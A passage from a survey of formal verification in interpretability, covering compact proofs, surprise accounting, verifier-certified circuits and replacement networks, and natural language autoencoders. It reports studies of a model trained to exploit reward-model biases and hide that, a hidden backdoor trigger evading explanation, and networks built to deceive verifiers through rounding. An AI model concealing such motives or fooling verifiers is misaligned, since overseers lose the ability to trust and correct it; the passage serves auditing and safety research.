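Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. If a and b are the inputs and c is a possible answer, the integral is

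∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs through a full circle and k is a frequency at which the cosine on the right repeats every 59 steps. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one thin rectangle of the area. The evidence for this is quite specific, since the formula requires the angle on a neuron's output side to be double the angle on its input side, and the weights fit this almost exactly.

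A program can therefore put an upper bound on the layer's error by checking how well the rectangles fill the area, without running the layer on every input. The bound is meaningful, but Gross told Filan it is rather loose. Rectangles that are too tall in one place make up for rectangles that are too short in another, and the researchers don't know why these errors cancel as well as they do.

The other extension concerns the networks trained on mathematical groups, which researchers had explained in three successive ways. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gave the third explanation and turned it into a proof. In the paper's main example, the network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles and so 14,400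 pairs.

The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other. Because of a symmetry in the explanation, this margin is the same for every pair. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever this bound is too small to overcome the margin, the real network must be right. The program ran three times as fast as brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

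### What the theorem leaves unproved

Wu and colleagues explain most clearly what such a program must guarantee. Given the weights and an explanation, it must return a lower bound that is valid even if the explanation is false. Otherwise someone could get a perfect result by submitting the explanation "this network is always right". With this guarantee, a false explanation leads to a valid but poor bound.

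Nobody has to trust the explanation, then, just as nobody has to trust the author of a Lean proof, so an AI agent could supply it. But this kind of program certifies the network's accuracy, which brute force can also establish without an explanation, while Lean's kernel certifies the statement the author wanted to prove.

A high bound is still evidence for the parts of the explanation that the proof uses, but the cubic proof uses only a few. Someone who believed that the head picks out the right number by some unknown means, and had never noticed that weight rises with size, could obtain the same 95.3%. According to Gross, none of the proofs uses one of the model's most striking features, which is that the attention score rises by a nearly constant amount with each step. The theorem would still hold if the score rose irregularly.

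The theorem also concerns only average accuracy. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and someone worried about rare but disastrous behaviour would want to know which inputs produce them. Gross says that the method adapts easily to claims about particular inputs, or to the claim that no bad input exists, but that the bounds may be much worse.

The trusted base is larger than Lean's. It includes the program and the general argument, which the researchers wrote by hand, with some steps only in outline. Gross says a proof assistant could check the argument. The researchers also treated computer arithmetic as exact and left rounding errors to later work. Everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest, so the definition of a right answer is not in dispute, but few of the things people want from a language model have a definition like that.

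### Whether a short proof means a good explanation

Gross and colleagues propose grading an explanation by both the length of the proof it leads to and the tightness of the proof's bound. Gross wanted a measure that nobody could game. In causal scrubbing, "the whole network" is a perfect explanation, because nothing remains outside it to disturb, but a proof based on that explanation would have to use brute force. "It computes the maximum" is no better as a basis for a proof, which would still have to establish that these weights do so. He suggests that an AI system that writes explanations could aim for short proofs and tight bounds, and that this would be safer than asking it for plausible labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favour the approach, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity (Jaburi is also an author of the study on groups).

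The networks trained on groups provide a test because three explanations of them were available. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from the first two alone, but the third often gave a bound close to the true accuracy. Their study of the weights had also found structure that both earlier explanations left out, so the bounds agree with their other evidence. However, the same team proposed the third explanation and wrote the proofs, and failing to find a proof from a rival explanation doesn't show that none exists.

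That points to a weakness in the grade, which depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the same number. When the number is 1, the first part contributes +10 and the second −10, and when it is 2 the signs are reversed, so the total is always 0. A program that saves computation by finding the worst value of each part separately gets −10 twice and reports −20, which can't occur. Gross and colleagues use a trick that moves the shared variation into one calculation and avoids most of this underestimate. In the sub-cubic proof it doubled the bound, from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation. The trick draws on knowledge of which parts vary most, but a researcher who had that knowledge and hadn't thought of the trick would have received about half the grade for the same explanation.

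Proof length can also be misleading. Part of the cubic proof's advantage over brute force comes from calculating shared quantities once and reusing them, which requires knowing how the model's parts connect but not what the model learned in training.

There is also no set way to weigh the two numbers against each other. Whether 95.3% with 34 million operations is better than 70.2% with 2 million depends on how much importance one chooses to give to the length of the proof.

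A low grade is the hardest to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, the proof may be clumsy, or the network may contain noise that has no explanation. Gross reports that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof for the networks that add, he found that he hadn't understood something. This gives some support for reading low grades as gaps in understanding, though it comes from one person's work on very simple networks. He said the grade, taken at face value, would make most current interpretability "horrible", hardly better than brute force. He doesn't draw that conclusion, because he thinks the field is doing reasonably well at discovering structure, even though it can't yet guarantee what a network will never do.

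### Presuming that there is no structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, published a response, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, together with the paper. ARC welcomes the finding that shorter proofs go with better explanations, but considers proofs about large networks unworkable. A proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question.

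Mathematicians face the same difficulty in other problems. The digits of π look random, and anyone would guess that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody has proved it. The Collatz conjecture, which Kumar briefly seemed to have disproved in Lean, is also unproved. Good informal arguments support both claims, but they assume that the numbers follow no special pattern.

ARC wants to make such reasoning precise. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. If someone later points out more structure, the estimate changes. For the four tables of noise, this means estimating the likely error instead of the worst possible one. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof, and its estimates come much closer to the true accuracy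 than the proved bounds do.

But unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be too high. Gross and colleagues' figures include a mild example. They replaced the noise in the four tables with random numbers of the same kind and calculated the largest error, which was typically about 1.31. The real error is 1.85, about 40% larger. That is far more than chance would explain, so the noise has some structure. The researchers suspect that training tolerates larger errors among larger numbers. The extra error does no harm in this model, where one step is worth about 7, but in a model with a smaller margin, presuming that the noise had no structure could have led to the wrong conclusion.

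### Surprise accounting

Proofs have two grades, length and tightness. ARC replaces them with one, measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. An explanation's grade is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

and lower is better. The first part counts how many things in the explanation happened to fit for no apparent reason. The second is the improbability of the behaviour to someone who knows the explanation.

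ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Seven gates combine the inputs in pairs until one value is left. Seven other gates do the same with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and some connections contain a NOT, which reverses the value. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The grade improves as someone notices more:

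1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each carries 1 bit. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. The NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern. In the first layer, a connection has one exactly when its counterpart in the other half does not, and in later layers the two always match. There are 15 such pairs, which cost 15 bits more. The halves now tend to disagree slightly, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
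4. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. These 7 pairs cost 7 bits. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", one half always gives the opposite of the other. One of them is therefore TRUE, and so is the output. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The last explanation amounts to a proof, though a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding a reversed copy of it, so there is probably nothing more to find.

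Such a grade penalises explanations that only list the facts. A table of all 256 outputs leaves no surprise, but it takes 256 bits to write down, so it scores no better than no explanation. The grade should also discourage selective reporting. A researcher who tried 1,000 circuits and published the best would have to add about 10 bits for the choice.

It is a less reliable guide during the search for an explanation. The third step finds most of the pattern that makes the circuit work but improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that kept only clear improvements might stop at the second step. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to have a computer adjust an explanation little by little until its total surprise is as low as possible.

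The grade also depends on how many inputs are counted. If only 50 of the circuit's inputs counted, the second explanation would need 1 + 20.75 = 21.75 bits, fewer than the 23 the complete one still needs. The complete explanation needs fewer bits only when at least 54 inputs are counted. The bit counts also rest on the assumption that AND and OR were equally likely to begin with. That is reasonable for a gate, but for the weights of a trained network, somebody has to decide which values would count as unsurprising.

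Surprise accounting also cannot choose between two explanations that contain the same amount of surprise and leave the same amount unexplained, as some of the thousands of labellings of the "exclusive or" network might. An explanation can also get a very good grade while missing structure that nobody has noticed. Suppose a developer has hidden a trigger in a network that makes it misbehave on one input in a trillion. An explanation that misses the trigger can still do well, because the network behaves as predicted on every input anyone has tried. A proof that no input causes misbehaviour would fail, because the trigger does. ARC hopes to catch such triggers by developing the explanation while the network trains, so that the explanation takes account of whatever put the trigger there.

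### An attempt on a language model

By 2026 researchers had tried to produce compact proofs for a small language model without writing each one by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, writes simple stories and has about a quarter as many weights as GPT-2 small.

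The proof would first treat the crosscoder's reconstruction as exact and calculate how well the model would then predict text. After that it would limit the difference between the reconstruction and the real activations, one layer at a time, by the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit is 0.40 after four layers and nearly 33 after eight.

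Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. If only one feature mattered to each neuron at a time, the proof could treat the features separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total at a neuron on average. The researchers raised this to 60% by adding a penalty during training, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80% by accepting a 20% larger reconstruction error.

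The method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of neurons, but across the whole model the errors grow until the bound is worthless. Gross had predicted this to Filan four weeks into the project. The result fits ARC's view that worst-case errors make proofs impractical for large networks, although the researchers still expect better ways of dividing up the calculation to reduce these errors. For now, they consider the measure of how strongly features interact more useful than the proof it came from.

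## Certifying circuits and replacement networks with formal verifiers

The compact proofs certify a network's accuracy, and the explanation only helps to shorten them. In 2026 two groups used existing verification software to prove statements about explanations themselves. One group certified circuits in small image models, and the other certified how closely replacement networks match parts of language models. Their results hold for every input in a stated region, not only for a sample.

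### What a verifier does

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unacceptable output. The set is usually continuous, so nobody could run the network on every input in it. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the set might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 0.01 in each pixel value. The unacceptable outputs would be those that rank another sign above "stop".

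Verifiers instead calculate bounds on each layer's output. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and someone claims that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the sum between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The verifier can then split the range of x at zero. The first term is 0 when x is negative and the second is 0 when x is positive, so the sum is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the claim.

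A larger network may need an enormous number of splits, so researchers set a time limit, after which the verifier returns "unknown". A verifier is sound if every claim it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts every true claim.

### Circuits that match the model over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits. They choose a few inputs, a distance ε and a tolerance δ. A circuit passes if

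‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within ε of a chosen input,

where the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero.

Verifiers work on a single network, so the researchers combine a copy of the circuit and the full model into one. Both parts receive the same input, and the combined network outputs both sets of logits. The verifier then tries to prove that the two sets never differ by more than δ.

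The search for a circuit starts with the whole model and removes one component at a time. A component stays out only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still passes. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with an ordinary test that compared the circuit and the model only on the chosen images, then checked the resulting circuits with the verifier.

They used four small image models and built each circuit for three images at a time. The components were neurons in the model for handwritten digits and filters, which detect small patterns across an image, in the others. (The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit model, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

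| Images | Components in model | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed | Size of certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

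The search method guarantees that all the certified circuits pass. The more informative result is that most sampled circuits failed, even though the permitted changes to the images are almost invisible in the paper's examples. Certification added only one to three components on average, but it was slow compared with the ordinary search, which took less than a second. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5% of cases where the verifier ran out of time.

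These figures depend on the size of the region and on the tolerance. For the digits, each pixel value could change by up to 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits kept about 29 of the 34 neurons, which made them hardly simpler than the model. Raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 reduced the certified circuits from 22 neurons to 12.

The researchers' choice of how to measure agreement matters even more, because the proofs, though exact, cover only that measure. In the main experiments with digits, signs and photographs, the verifier compared only the logit of the correct answer. The other logits could change, so a certified circuit could still rank a wrong digit first when the model did not. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring that the correct digit keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. Under this measure, 73% of the sampled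 digit circuits passed, compared with 19% under the original one, and they had only about five neurons.

The verifier can remove the need to choose an arbitrary value to replace an ablated activation, which was a problem in the tests of the GPT-2 circuit. In a second set of experiments, the circuit processes one fixed image while the components outside it take any values they could have on images in the region. Circuits found by replacing activations with zeros passed this test in 38 to 58% of cases, depending on the model, and those found by using averages passed in 33 to 63%. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others. In the photograph model, though, all three methods kept around 65 of the 72 filters, and the verifier timed out on 31% of the circuits being compared.

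### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that does the job, because it should be the easiest to understand. Hadad and colleagues show with a toy network that "smallest" can mean at least four things. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six gates:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ outputs x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

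The network combines all six gates with XOR ("exclusive or"). Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if XORing its gates gives x₂ for every input.

| Meaning | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular gate breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single gate breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
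| Subset-minimal | Removing any gate or group of gates breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer gates | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is the most misleading. Removing only v₂ or only v₃ breaks it, so a researcher who ablates one gate at a time will conclude that all three are needed. But removing both leaves v₁, which is sufficient on its own.

The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no gates. According to the first, the network reads x₂ directly, and according to the second, it recovers x₂ from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. Both are subset-minimal, as are the three other pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Certifying that a circuit is faithful and has no superfluous parts therefore doesn't guarantee that it is the only explanation, and neither did the perfect tests of Méloux and colleagues.

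Removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits have this property when the verifier checks changes to the input and to the components outside the circuit simultaneously, over suitable regions. The verifier's check covers every permitted value of each component outside the circuit, including the value that component would take if it joined the circuit. This argument assumes that any combination of permitted values can occur, which may not be true of components that depend on each other.

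To find the smallest circuit, they look for sets of components whose removal breaks the model. Under the same property, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such set, so it must be at least as large as the smallest collection that includes a member of every set found so far. In some runs on the digit model, the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit of this size, so that circuit was provably as small as possible.

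### Finding a circuit and checking one

Fast methods are unlikely to solve these problems in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how the computation required grows with the size of a network made only of layers of neurons. Even finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it on the input, but as with other NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly.

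If the circuit has to work on every possible input, even checking it is hard, because the check has to rule out exceptions among all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder still. Checking a finished proof in Lean is routine, but a circuit is not itself a proof that it works on every input, and the separate proof it would need might be very long.

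Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. But a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is quick to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at this easier task. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

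Such results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They don't believe their results should discourage interpretability research, and they recommend looking for easier questions whose answers are still useful. One option is to check only a small region around a few images. This is also NP-hard in general, but a verifier can often do it for a network with a few dozen components.

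### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Language models are far too large for this treatment as a whole. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify one layer at a time and ask how far a replacement network can depart from the part it imitates. For a set H of activations, they call a replacement network δ-equivalent to the model if, for every h in H,

- ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations
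- ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder, which imitates a layer of neurons (MLP)

The symbol ‖ ‖∞ stands for the largest difference in any single coordinate. If δ is 0.1, every number in the replacement's output is off by at most 0.1 for activations in H.

To build H, the researchers took a sentence and picked a word with several meanings. They rewrote the text before that word in various ways and recorded the model's activations at the word each time. H is the box that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value in every coordinate.

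They first searched these boxes for activations that changed as many of the 20 strongest features as possible. They measured the overlap between the original and new lists of 20 as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If 10 of the 20 features remain, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers for boxes built by replacing one word with a synonym and for boxes built by having a language model rephrase the sentence.

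| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

Ordinary paraphrases probably change fewer features than the table suggests. A box with hundreds or thousands of coordinates contains combinations of values that no sentence produces, and the search could use them. The paper's opening example has the same weakness. For a request for help with culturing a sample, four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels. The paper presents their disappearance as the effect of a trivial synonym, and its appendix gives the change from "someone" to "somebody" as an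 example. But according to the same appendix, a search inside the box removed the four features. The figures do show that small shifts in the activations can replace much of what an auditor would read.

The model may also cause some of the change. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that swapped in a single synonym. If the model computes something different, a faithful replacement network should show different features. A replacement that always showed the same harmless features would score a perfect overlap but be worthless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also certify the error δ, which compares the replacement directly with the model.

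### A tighter bound and few guaranteed features

The verifier found substantial errors in every layer of GPT-2, and they grew towards the later layers. Loose calculation can't explain all of this growth, because the researchers also searched for actual activations with large errors, and the errors they found grew too.

They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6, using a verification method to calculate the set of errors that could occur around each example and a penalty to shrink that set. The certified bound fell by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used about 14 features at once on average, down from 74, but its reconstructions of the original sentences were slightly worse.

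Even after a 90% reduction, the retrained autoencoder's median error bound was still about 50, although the typical box extended only 0.7 from its centre in its widest coordinate. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. In a separate experiment with much smaller boxes, extending 0.01 in every coordinate, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. The method therefore helps when the activations can vary a good deal, but makes the bound worse when they can hardly vary.

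The verifier can also certify that a feature remains among the 20 strongest. It calculates the lowest value the feature can take in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 could, the feature must stay in the top 20. Only two or three of the original 20 features passed after retraining. The others may also stay, but the verifier can't guarantee it. The replacement was by then much closer to the model, so Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number largely to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

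Each of these guarantees applies to only one layer. Ideally, the verifier would start with a set of sentences and follow it through the whole model, but the bounds become too loose, as they did in the attempt to write a compact proof for a small language model. Ladner and Althoff avoid this by building a new box from recorded activations at each layer. The certificates for separate layers would combine into one for the whole model if every output a layer could produce from inputs in its box fell inside the next layer's box. The boxes are currently too small for that, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's layer 6, and larger boxes would produce looser bounds. Ladner and Althoff hope to close the gap with more computing time and by training models to be easier to verify.

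### What the certificates depend on

Unlike Lean's kernel, a mature neural-network verifier is a large library that has to run on several kinds of hardware, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving such a program correct as close to infeasible. Hadad and colleagues relied on a verifier called α,β-CROWN. Ladner and Althoff relied on one called CORA, and although they used Lean to check the mathematical steps they had added to CORA's method, they still had to trust CORA itself.

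When a verifier rejects a claim, it can often supply a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Accepted claims are harder to confirm, so the verifier needs to write out a proof that a smaller program can check, as in Lean. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this to Marabou, another verifier. For a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, writing the proofs added only 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. The first checker was ordinary C++ code and might have contained mistakes, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a version that has been formally proved correct.

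There is therefore a small checker for statements about neural networks that has itself been proved correct. But few verifiers can produce proofs that such a checker can check, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that the size of the proofs limits their use.

A correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer, because verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In one common number format, with rounding downwards, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Hardware that runs many calculations in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

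*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that broke guarantees from a supposedly complete verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

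Rounding errors are unlikely to matter much for an ordinary image model with a tolerance of 2. They matter more if the network's supplier wants to deceive the verifier. Programmers could repair the bugs that Kumar's false proof in Lean exploited, but protecting against a network designed to deceive the verifier would require verifying the calculation as a particular computer performs it, which Szász and colleagues argue is considerably harder.

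### The label remains a matter of judgment

A certificate for a circuit doesn't establish what any of its components does. In an example from Hadad and colleagues that uses a photograph of a bird, the certified circuit contained one filter in the first layer that the sampled circuit lacked. This filter responded strongly to the area under the bird, where most of the disturbance to the image was. They suggest that the filter may help to stabilise the signal there. That is a reasonable guess, but the verifier checked only the circuit's output.

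The labels on a replacement network's features can also be wrong. Even if an autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly, a feature labelled "mold growth" may respond to something else. Ladner and Althoff mention a related problem, that the network may have no feature for something dangerous.

Labels can have guarantees of a weaker, statistical kind. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a concept such as "cat" as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present. A label is good if this function agrees with the neuron's activity on most images. Researchers can measure agreement only on a sample, and the paper limits how misleading the sample can be. If agreement means the share of images on which the two match, then with 95% confidence the error for every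 concept on the list is at most

√(ln(2 × number of concepts / 0.05) / (2 × number of images)).

With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, this comes to 2.3 percentage points, so the label that scores best on the sample is at most 4.6 points worse than the best label on the list.

The result holds for images drawn at random from the same source and for a list fixed in advance. If the list contains "cat" and "car" but not "V shape", adding images will never produce the label that Cammarata now prefers for neuron 4e:55. A neuron and a concept can also match on most images but rarely occur together. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept is present in 0.1%. They match on 95% of images, almost always because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, but the concept appears in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron. Other measures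 of similarity avoid this problem but may need many more images, so the researcher has to choose among them before the guarantee is meaningful.

### The case for exact explanations of small domains

These methods may already offer, in principle, most of what someone needs to repair a model. A programmer can fix a fault without a complete account of the program, by locating the code responsible, changing it, and checking that the change removes the fault without causing another. Similarly, an exact explanation of a few components on a limited set of inputs could be enough to debug a network, provided that a verifier can rule out exceptions within that set. The proofs Claude wrote for the RISC-V library are useful in this way.

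On this view it doesn't matter much that a network has several valid explanations. Removing v₁ from the network with six gates makes the output 0 for every input, whether one thinks the network "really" reads x₂ directly or recovers it from the other gates. A developer who wanted to stop the network from reporting x₂ could rely on that result. Human-readable labels would help the developer decide where to look, but the guarantee wouldn't depend on them or on who suggested the repair.

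This seems right for faults that can be described precisely, and it is more realistic than certifying a whole language model. But someone has to define the set of inputs. That can be done for pixel values within 0.01 of a photograph, or for the sentences that a few templates can generate, though a computer may be able to run those sentences one by one without a verifier. Requests for help with growing a pathogen don't form a precisely defined set. A developer can certify a repair for a list of some of these requests, or for a box drawn around their activations, but the next person to ask may use words that neither covers.

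## Natural language autoencoders, explanations trained to pass their own test

Formal verifiers can certify how closely a circuit or a replacement network matches a model, but they can't check the words people use to describe its parts. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that writes such descriptions and scores them automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to recover the activation from the description. The score depends on how closely the recovered activation matches the original. Anthropic has used the method to examine new Claude models before release.

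### From activation to text and back

Each training step has four parts:

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads some text. The researchers record its activation at one position in one layer, as a long list of numbers.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe the activation. The activation itself takes the place of one word in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
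3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers of the same length.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between the two lists, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small distances.

Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense at step 2 because they were never trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses before starting the steps above. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from this starting point.

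The faithfulness score is called the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on Claude's guesses, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for the models in the paper.

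Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without Claude's guesses, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE went up.

### Looking for a planted motive

To test whether the descriptions are useful, the researchers had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and try to find the motive behind its odd habits. The model's makers had planted this motive in two steps. They first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

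In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data that had planted the motive found it 12 to 15% of the time when they could read the verbalizer's descriptions. Without the descriptions, agents found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

This is a clear improvement, although most attempts still failed. The researchers also took activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the fictional study. Auditors can still use this method, since they can copy any model they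 investigate, but some of the success may come from the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation.

### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target model was reading, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. One description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about specific details, according to figures quoted in the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

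Anyone can catch these mistakes by reading the passage. Claims about what the model intends or believes are much harder to check, and nobody knows whether the verbalizer gets them wrong more or less often. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means.

A false claim should contribute little to recovering the activation, so the researchers deleted claims one at a time to test whether the reconstructor could be used to detect false ones. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

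The better evidence for the descriptions comes from outside the pair. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. In another case, the descriptions indicated the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the rest of the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

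### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that set off the activation, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry". According to the second, the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

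If an activation contains information about what the model will do next, as it apparently did for the rhyme, a true statement of the plan can improve the reconstruction and therefore the score. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they argue that the statement scores well because of its effect on the reconstruction, and that a false statement with the same effect would score equally well.

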